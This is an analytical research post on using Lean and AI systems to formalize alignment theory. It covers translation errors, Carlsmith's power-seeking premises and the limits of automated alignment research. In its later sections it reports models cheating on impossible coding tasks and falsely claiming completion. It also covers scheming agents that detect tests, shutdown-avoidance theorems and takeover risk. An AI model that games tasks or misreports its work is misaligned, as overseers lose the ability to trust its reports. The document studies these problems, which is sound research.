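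The philosopher Imre Lakatos criticized formalism and stressed how mathematics grows through informal argument. But his work suggests that formalizing early can be useful, because a precise claim that turns out to be wrong can expose a hidden assumption. His *Proofs and Refutations* follows the history of a formula about solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In a well-known proof, one imagines removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat.

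But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The proof fails for this solid because its surface has two separate pieces, so it can't all be stretched flat after one face is removed. The counterexample exposed the proof's assumption that this was always possible, which mathematicians could then add to the theorem as a condition.

Alignment research has similar cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. Such an agent never has to reason about itself as a physical object that could be damaged or changed. This assumption gave Benson-Tilsen and Soares trouble formalizing survival, and it could have gone unnoticed in an informal essay.

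A commenter on Wentworth's post makes a related argument for proofs about real devices. If engineers prove that a device leaks nothing and it leaks anyway, at least one of their assumptions must be false. Perhaps the device vibrates and their model left out vibrations. Without the proof, they would have less idea where to look.

On balance, I think the defense is right about definitions that people treat as guesses. The hollow cube was useful because mathematicians went looking for solids for which the formula failed. POWER has also taught people a lot because Thorstad and others tested it with cases like Dreamland. The danger is greater when a result becomes known by its informal name before anyone has tested the definition this way, as with the unqualified claim about power-seeking in Turner's early blog post.

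## Can AI systems do the formalizing, and who checks the statements?

Treating a definition as a guess means formalizing it, testing it and often starting over. This used to take a lot of work because somebody had to write every version in Lean by hand. AI systems now write most of the code in many projects, so trying another definition takes much less work. But somebody still has to check that the code matches the original idea, and AI systems can produce code faster than people can read it.

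### What AI systems can formalize

*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 1,000 unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, as of January 2026. General-purpose models completed between 5 and 11 percent of them in one attempt, and at most 20.5 percent in 32 attempts. Lean's standard tactics completed 8.4 percent without any AI, more than GPT 5.2 did in one attempt.

Newer systems are far better. On June 1, the best system on Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, which uses a public set of hard problems, had solved 45. By September 2, the best system had solved 264, though part of the increase came from problems added over the summer.

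AI systems can also formalize whole research papers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, divide this work among several AI agents. One writes an outline of the paper in Lean with the proofs missing, and another compares the main statements with the originals. Other agents each prove one lemma, and a repair agent changes the outline when part of it turns out to be wrong. People supply the paper and a list of the theorems they want. The test cases were two papers on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős:

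| Run | Main theorems | Lines of Lean | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums that are irrational | 4 | 8,513 | 11.6 | $257 |
| Problem 1196 | 1 | 3,988 | 11.5 | $189 |
| Problems 164 and 1217 | 2 | 14,592 | 40.7 | $624 |

The third run started from the second run's finished code, and its line count includes that code. Altogether, the system produced about 23,000 lines for $1,070, or less than five cents a line, at the usual price of GPT-5.5, which all the agents used. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

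Formalizing a new proof can take less time than finding it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's unreleased model spent about 88 hours developing its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids, then 17 more hours formalizing and verifying it.

The total amount of code is growing quickly too. Lean Pool, an archive that AI agents maintain, contained 129 projects with about 900,000 lines in July 2026. By September, it had 211 projects with 3.2 million lines (Ilin 2026, *Lean Pool*). AI systems wrote the proofs in 102 of the 211 projects, people wrote them in 70, and the other 39 are mixed.

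### How often the translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5 percent of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems, written in ordinary language, were "meaningfully correct". Comparable rates for translations into Lean are hard to find, because someone who knows the mathematics has to compare each statement with its original.

In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the system had to formalize seven main theorems, and at least two of its first versions were faulty. One stated an upper bound on an infinite sum. Mathlib assigns 0 to any infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … counts as 0, which is below any positive bound. The Lean statement therefore also held for sums that grow without bound, until the agents added the condition that the sum converges. The other mistake similarly involved a limit that mathlib sets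 to 0 when a quantity grows without bound.

Two out of seven is a very small sample, and it includes only the mistakes that the agents noticed. A false statement eventually causes trouble because nobody can prove it. In the same project, for example, an agent found that a lemma it was supposed to prove would imply 1 ≤ 0. But a statement that is too weak is usually *easier* to prove than the correct one, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

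Yanahama and Sannai list the main ways in which AI translations go wrong. A definition may not match the concept, an assumption may be missing or superfluous, or the goal in the code may differ from the original. Words like "every" and "some" may apply to the wrong part of a sentence, and Lean may default to the wrong kind of number. They cite a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations in which wrong definitions were the most common problem. Models have improved a lot since then, but the finding is still a bad sign for alignment theory, where most of the important definitions are new.

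### Who did what

Several recent papers document how people and AI systems divided the work. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) examines how many attention heads a very simple one-layer model needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of *n* bits. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text.

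For functions that depend only on the number of 1s, the number of heads needed is the number of times the output changes as the number of 1s goes from 0 to *n*. For example, "at least three of the five bits are 1" changes once, so one head is enough. "The number of 1s is odd" changes at every step, so it needs five heads for five bits.

People chose this question and worked hard to specify it exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol then worked on it for about 9.6 hours without further help, web access or Lean, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers asked for a Lean version of the core results only after that, and it took the model another 22 minutes. The researchers then selected the theorems for the paper and reorganized the code so that others could read and reuse it. A Lean expert checked that each formal statement matched the written one.

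The model spent long periods on stalled searches and repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it. The researchers had already obtained the results in an earlier run, but the model had no access to that run during the documented one.

The 22 minutes are probably a poor guide to how long an alignment argument would take. The number of attention heads in a precisely specified model is already a mathematical quantity, so the AI system had little to interpret, but nobody has a comparable definition of manipulation.

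Mayer gave AI agents an even larger share of the work in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (November 2026). The paper answers a question Vanessa Kosoy asked about two ways to describe a string of letters compactly. One builds the string by interleaving shorter strings, so that "abc" and "ABC" become "aAbBcC". The other copies letters at regular intervals from earlier in the string. Kosoy wanted to know how much longer the second kind of description can be than the first, because a low enough limit would guarantee that an efficient program for predicting the next letter makes few mistakes.

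She had proved that for a string of length *n*, the second description is longer by a factor of at most about *n*^(1/3). Mayer's paper lowers this to about *n*^(1/4) and proves that no smaller exponent works. For a string of a million letters, ignoring constants, the factor drops from 100 to about 32. The new bound is still too large to give the guarantee Kosoy wanted.

AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The agents were Anthropic and OpenAI models, and they reviewed one another's work. Mayer chose the questions and research directions, selected results, commented on drafts, read the main text in full and reviewed the proofs in the appendix. He also checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

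The Lean code covers every numbered step of the paper's own argument and uses only the standard axioms. The paper discloses that some of the results it takes from other people appear as unproved hypotheses. Mayer checked the main definitions and statements, which matters because a bad definition can change what the theorem means, while a badly stated lemma does no harm if the main theorem still follows.

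Readers can see what people changed in the Aumann project because Axiom Math published the inputs and outputs of its system AxiomProver for two theorems. People then cleaned up the Lean version of Aumann's agreement theorem by hand. For the variant about partial belief, the final folder contains a copy of AxiomProver's output.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

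Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean proof and about 216 do not.

The first withdrawals came after a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

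Trying to formalize the faulty argument would have exposed the sign error, because the kernel would have rejected that step, but might not have exposed the incorrect statements.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which had been formally verified. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell argues that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds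 of Breakthroughs*.

A Lean proof doesn't make a result understandable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. Some mathematicians also suspect that OpenAI's model chose many of the questions, because they are so specific. In alignment theory, a model that chose its own definition of "power" could prove hundreds of correct theorems about a property that nobody is worried about.

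### What is left to read

OpenAI had released ten other results in August, each with a Lean proof. Finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to company figures quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the model. It says the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and takes responsibility for their correctness.

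The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean to check the proofs can concentrate on the formal statements of the ten results, but those statements can depend on many definitions, and the reader has to find the ones that matter.

Yanahama and Sannai's tool finds the definitions a reader has to check to know what a theorem means. Suppose a theorem states that most optimal robots avoid shutdown. The statement uses a definition called `optimal`, which uses another called `value`. The proof uses a lemma about swapping rewards, which depends on dozens of other lemmas. The tool follows the links from the statement to `optimal` and from there to `value`. The reader has to check `value` because if it were a placeholder that always returned 0, every policy would count as optimal and the theorem would mean something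 quite different. The tool ignores links that occur only in proofs, such as the one to the lemma, because they can't change what the theorem means.

How much reading this saves depends on the project. For one version of Carleson's theorem, a result about representing functions as sums of waves, the number of declarations to review fell from 1,963 to 5. For theorems on the distribution of prime numbers, it fell from 213–315 to one or two. The average reduction was 69 percent in a physics library and much smaller in the cryptography project mentioned earlier.

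Yanahama and Sannai point out that they counted declarations and did not measure the time people spend on them. One definition of manipulation could take longer to evaluate than fifty definitions about prime numbers.

The tool also treats mathlib as trusted and leaves its definitions off the list. That is reasonable, since many people have reviewed them, but it means the tool wouldn't have helped with the infinite sum in the Erdős project. Mathlib's definition of a sum works as its designers intended, but the reader has to know that it gives an infinite sum without a limit the value 0.

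### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can also compare statements with their originals. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the reviewing agent receives each theorem in ordinary language, the outline's description of it and the Lean statement. It reports any differences in the assumptions, definitions and conclusion, but can't edit anything. The agents that prove lemmas also examine each statement and try to refute it with simple cases before they use much compute on a proof.

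Since all these agents use the same model, they might all misread a sentence in the same way. Mayer used models from two companies, which probably reduces this risk, but models trained on similar text could still share some misunderstandings.

Lean Pool ran an AI service that reviewed projects submitted by people and agents. It checked whether a project's statements matched the results they were supposed to represent, and it also assessed novelty, sources and code quality. The median cost per report was $0.20 for 285 early reports and $89 for six from a newer version, although the two figures were calculated differently. The archive later redesigned the service again and paused it.

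Most of the reports approved the submission. Ilin notes that nobody independently labeled the reviews as right or wrong, so it is unclear how many bad statements got through. One could measure this by taking statements that experts have already checked, swapping two arguments or deleting a condition in half of them, and counting how many altered statements the reviewer catches and how many unaltered ones it rejects. The mistakes in `safetyConstraint` and `deferencePrinciple` from the 2025 paper would make good test cases.

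### What alignment theory lacks

An alignment researcher complained, probably in early 2025, that mathlib contained almost no game theory, so even if an AI system with perfect reasoning appeared the next day, they would have no framework for checking its proofs about the questions they cared about.

People have since formalized much of game theory in Lean, including the work on programs that read each other's code, but in separate projects. Lean Pool includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems and provability logic, which are useful for studying such programs. Mathlib itself probably still lags behind these projects. Ilin writes that it lacks definitions and theorems that much research-level mathematics needs, and that it grows only at a steady rate because people review every addition strictly.

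Separate projects are also harder to combine. When Lean Pool moved to the stable release of Lean 4.34, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling until somebody repaired them. Axiom Math guarantees its proof of Aumann's theorem only for Lean 4.28. AI agents can do many of these repairs, but they can't make two projects define "agent" the same way. If one project defines an agent as a program and another as a policy in a Markov decision process, using a theorem from one in the other requires first proving how the definitions are related.

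A shared library of games, policies and agents would also reduce the amount of reading. Experts could review its definitions once, and readers of a new theorem about shutdown would then have to check only the definitions specific to that theorem.

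## How much of conceptual alignment work could proofs settle?

AI systems make formalizing easier, but that helps only with claims that a proof can help settle. Conceptual papers mix several kinds of claim, often in one sentence. One example is "advanced AI systems will resist being switched off". Once somebody defines "resist", it may follow that certain agents in a given model resist. Whether trained systems resemble those agents is an empirical question, and whether anyone will build such systems is a matter of forecasting.

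| Kind of claim | Example | What a proof can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence within a fixed model | Most assignments of rewards send the robot to the hall | Settle it |
| Impossibility result | No agent that meets certain conditions leaves its off button alone | Settle it for every agent that meets the conditions |
| Choice of definition | POWER captures what people mean by power | Sharpen it, by showing what follows from each candidate |
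| Empirical premise | Training picks at random among the goals that fit the data | Sharpen it, by showing which facts the conclusion needs |
| Forecast | Companies will build such systems by 2070 | Check that the probabilities are consistent, and no more |
| Value judgment | Losing control of the future would be a catastrophe | Show that two values conflict, and no more |

Proofs have the clearest advantage over experiments when the goal is to show that something is impossible. Even if a hundred designs for a shutdown button fail, the next one might work. Thornley's theorems cover every agent that meets their conditions, including agents nobody has thought of yet.

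A theorem can show what to measure to test an empirical premise. The debate theorem, for example, turns the worry about small lies into a question about *K*, the limit on how much a computation amplifies errors. Somebody still has to find out how large *K* is for the questions people care about.

Logic constrains forecasts and values very little. If someone gives a 30 percent chance to a catastrophe by 2050 and a 20 percent chance to one by 2070, at least one of the numbers is wrong. But infinitely many consistent forecasts remain, and we can't choose among them by proof alone. Similarly, a proof can show that two values conflict in some situation, but not which one should take priority.

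### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in April 2021, and at more than 10 percent in May 2022. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply:

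$$P(1 \land \dots \land 6) = P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(3 \mid 1,2)\cdots P(6 \mid 1,\dots,5).$$

This rule is the only part of the argument that a proof fully settles. It also limits how much a theorem about a single premise can change the total probability. If all six premises had the same probability and the total were 5 percent, each would have a probability of about 61 percent. (These aren't Carlsmith's numbers.) A theorem that made one premise certain would raise the total to only about 8 percent.

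The argument starts with the claim that it will become possible and affordable to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using models of the world that are reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would achieve. The claim is a forecast about technology and costs. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he considers superintelligence within two to three years quite plausible, but that it could also take ten. The timing depends partly on how quickly companies can find training data for tasks that are hard to grade, and no theorem can establish how quickly they will.

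Carlsmith then claims there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. One reason he considers is that their properties may arise as byproducts of sophistication. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this some support, since an agent that succeeds at enough long tasks must have learned a model of its environment, though it may not plan with that model. Game theory can also contribute, since two companies might face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each builds a risky system although both would prefer that neither did. Given the payoffs, the proof takes one line, so people will argue about whether the payoffs are right.

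Most alignment theorems bear on the next premise, that building APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Thornley's theorems support this premise by ruling out a class of designs. Hudson's transformation counts against the premise if developers can make it work outside small grid worlds. But "much harder" refers to engineering effort, which no theorem measures.

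Carlsmith also tries not to assume that agents maximize a utility function. His APS systems pursue objectives, but they could have preferential gaps. Anyone who uses Thornley's Second Theorem to support the premise therefore also has to assume that APS systems have complete preferences. Anyone who uses the power-seeking theorems has to answer Thorstad's objection that permuted goals may not be goals an agent could easily have had.

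The premise is about every input a system would receive in deployment, and testers can try only some of them. A proof about the actual system could cover them all, but it would need a specification of aligned behavior, which nobody has written.

Restating the premise in ordinary English can change it too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with claims that evidence could support. Its counterpart to this one is that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, which omits the comparison of difficulty. Some systems could end up misaligned through carelessness even if alignment were easy. A Lean version would have to include the comparison or openly leave it out.

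The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power and do great damage, for instance more than $1 trillion in total. Probability theory can show why rare failures matter. If a system seeks power on one input in a billion and meets a billion inputs, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent, assuming failures are independent. That assumption is doubtful because copies of a model share flaws, and the calculation leaves out how much damage a failure does.

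The next claim is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. That depends on how people and other AI systems respond to early incidents. In a simple model, each incident causes a random number of further incidents, with a fixed average. A standard theorem about chain reactions shows that if the average is 0.9, the chain always dies out, after ten incidents on average, but if it is 1.1, the chain may grow without limit. However, people who have just seen a serious incident might lower the average by shutting systems down, or the systems might raise it by learning from the incident.

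Carlsmith's final claim, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is mostly a value judgment. He means disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and he doesn't assume that people should always keep power. If such systems then ran a very happy world, someone who cares only about total happiness might not call this a catastrophe, while someone who also cares about people controlling their own future would. A proof can show that each verdict follows from the values behind it, but can't settle which values to hold.

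### Has anyone measured the share?

No proof could settle any of the six premises by itself, but theorems bear on parts of at least four of them.

There appears to be no published estimate of the share of alignment papers or claims that could be formalized. The closest figures are for papers on other subjects, whose theorems were already stated mathematically. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean with their authors' help. The system proved all 12 results in a paper on optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging things as efficiently as possible. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two, neither of them a main result.

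Anyone making a similar count for alignment would first have to decide what a single claim is. Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment is one sentence, but it contains a definition of power-seeking, a claim about every input and a comparison of effort, so someone could count it as one claim or as ten.

The percentage of claims checked could also mislead. Suppose Lean checks 19 of a paper's 20 claims, or 95 percent, and the remaining claim is that trained systems behave like the agents in the model. The paper's conclusion about real systems is then no more certain than that unchecked claim.

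A list of assumptions would be more useful than a percentage. *PaperFormalizer* includes one for each Lean theorem, linking every hypothesis in the code to the assumption it formalizes and marking those the paper left implicit. The paper's author can then check the assumptions one by one without reading the proof. For an alignment paper, the implicit assumptions would probably be the most interesting.

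### The case for automating theory

Irving and several colleagues founded the nonprofit Resolution, initially called Sequent, in 2026. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

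In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. AI models are best at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proving theorems. If people write down a model of the problem, AI systems can propose conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples, and run numerical experiments. People can then spend their time trying out definitions. Irving adds that AI companies do hardly any theory, because experiments have worked so well for them.

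The plan uses proofs to filter ideas. An automated research program will produce far more ideas than people can follow up, and a failed proof is a reason to drop one. In its launch announcement, Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". That seems right for establishing whether something holds throughout a model, but a single experiment may be more useful than many proofs for testing whether the model fits a trained network.

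Resolution seeks asymptotic guarantees rather than proofs that neural networks are safe. Such a guarantee shows that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low with enough data or training time. Its usefulness depends on how much is enough. For example, bounds of 1/√*n* and 1/log₁₀ *n* on that chance after *n* examples both go to zero as *n* grows, but the first reaches 1 percent at 10,000 examples and the second only at 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than anyone could ever collect.

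Irving also wants negative results. He told 80,000 Hours about an obstacle Beth Barnes found at OpenAI when she had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated, false argument because neither debater could find the flaw in it, and saying that there is a mistake somewhere doesn't persuade a judge. Theorists can describe this obstacle mathematically, but Irving says there is no good solution yet. The debate theorem he checked in Lean avoids it by assuming that an honest debater can check every step.

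An obstacle like this could lead developers to choose another training method, collect more data or slow down. Irving points out that complexity theorists celebrate such results. Three famous ones show that whole families of proof methods can't settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

A failure in a simple model can be more informative than a success. If a method fails even when the model assumes a perfectly reliable judge, it will probably also fail with a real one. A success under that assumption is much weaker evidence that the method would work in practice. But a failure in the model predicts a real failure only if the model makes the method's task easier than it really is. A method might fail in the model because the model left out something that would have helped, such as the judge's freedom to ask questions.

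### Research that is hard to check

In May 2026, Irving published a gloomier paper with Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents help align the next generation of agents, which then help align the one after that. At each stage, the research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). This assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

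Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have a clear standard of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a mathematical result is one of their examples of a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as recognizing a bus in a picture. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the ones where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether an honesty test measures the kind of honesty that matters, or combining many pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

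For example, ten papers might each conclude that the next agent isn't scheming, and all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. Suppose each paper always reaches this conclusion if it's true, and reaches it 20 percent of the time if the agent is scheming. Before reading any of them, we consider both possibilities equally likely. If the papers' errors are independent, the ten together reduce the chance of scheming to about one in ten million. If the papers are all right or all wrong together, the chance is still about 17 percent. Lean could check both calculations, but someone has to judge which one applies to the ten papers.

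Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. The paper cites company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples.

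In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Later evidence may come too late to correct a wrong safety assessment, because developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Irving gave 80,000 Hours a rough illustration in which each new superintelligent model has a 20 percent chance of being weak and a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. Developers would notice a weak model and fix it, but they couldn't fix a takeover. At that rate, the chance of getting through five models without a takeover is about 33 percent.

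### How the two positions fit together

Irving's two positions are compatible because the plan is to turn as much alignment research as possible into crisp tasks, and the warning is about whatever remains fuzzy. Resolution cites the paper in its launch announcement and isn't confident that automation will work in time. It also calls its future theories and proofs "toy" and plans to test their predictions in experiments, so that either the proofs or the experiments could catch a false idea.

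Theory might also make the fuzzy part smaller. Bowkis and colleagues note that an assessment based on fewer pieces of evidence is easier to put together. Replacing fifty experiments with one theorem would help, though the assessment would then depend heavily on the theorem's assumptions.

Choosing what to prove still takes informal judgment. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are still worse at it than the best researchers. Carlsmith counts attempts to formalize agency as conceptual research. The proofs in such work are ordinary mathematics, but formal methods can't show that a formalization is the right one.

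Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating conceptual research, but he expects most of the help to come from experiments. AI systems could first automate experimental alignment research, then use that research to improve how people judge arguments. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test whether those people do better with AI help. Success would show that the help works on mistakes researchers knew how to plant, but those may not be the mistakes that matter most.

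A commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that a person can usually check an AI system's claim that an analysis lacks an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same difficulty. A company that asks an AI system for a better network design also can't tell what the system failed to suggest. But the company can measure whether the design it gets is an improvement, while an idea missing from a safety argument may not show up in any measurement. Lean doesn't help here, because it can't detect what a model leaves out.

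Proofs could make definitions worse if an automated system chooses the definitions. Suppose a system tries 1,000 definitions of manipulation, of which 100 are adequate, and keeps each one for which it can prove that some agent never manipulates anyone. Weak definitions make this easier to prove. If the system succeeds with 5 percent of the adequate definitions and 20 percent of the inadequate ones, it keeps 5 adequate definitions and 180 inadequate ones, all with valid proofs. The share of adequate definitions falls from 10 percent to less than 3 percent.

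Bowkis and colleagues describe this same optimization pressure, but with a human reviewer in place of the kernel. People can prevent it by fixing the definition, and the cases it has to get right, before the search starts. The system can then get a proof accepted only by solving the problem they set.
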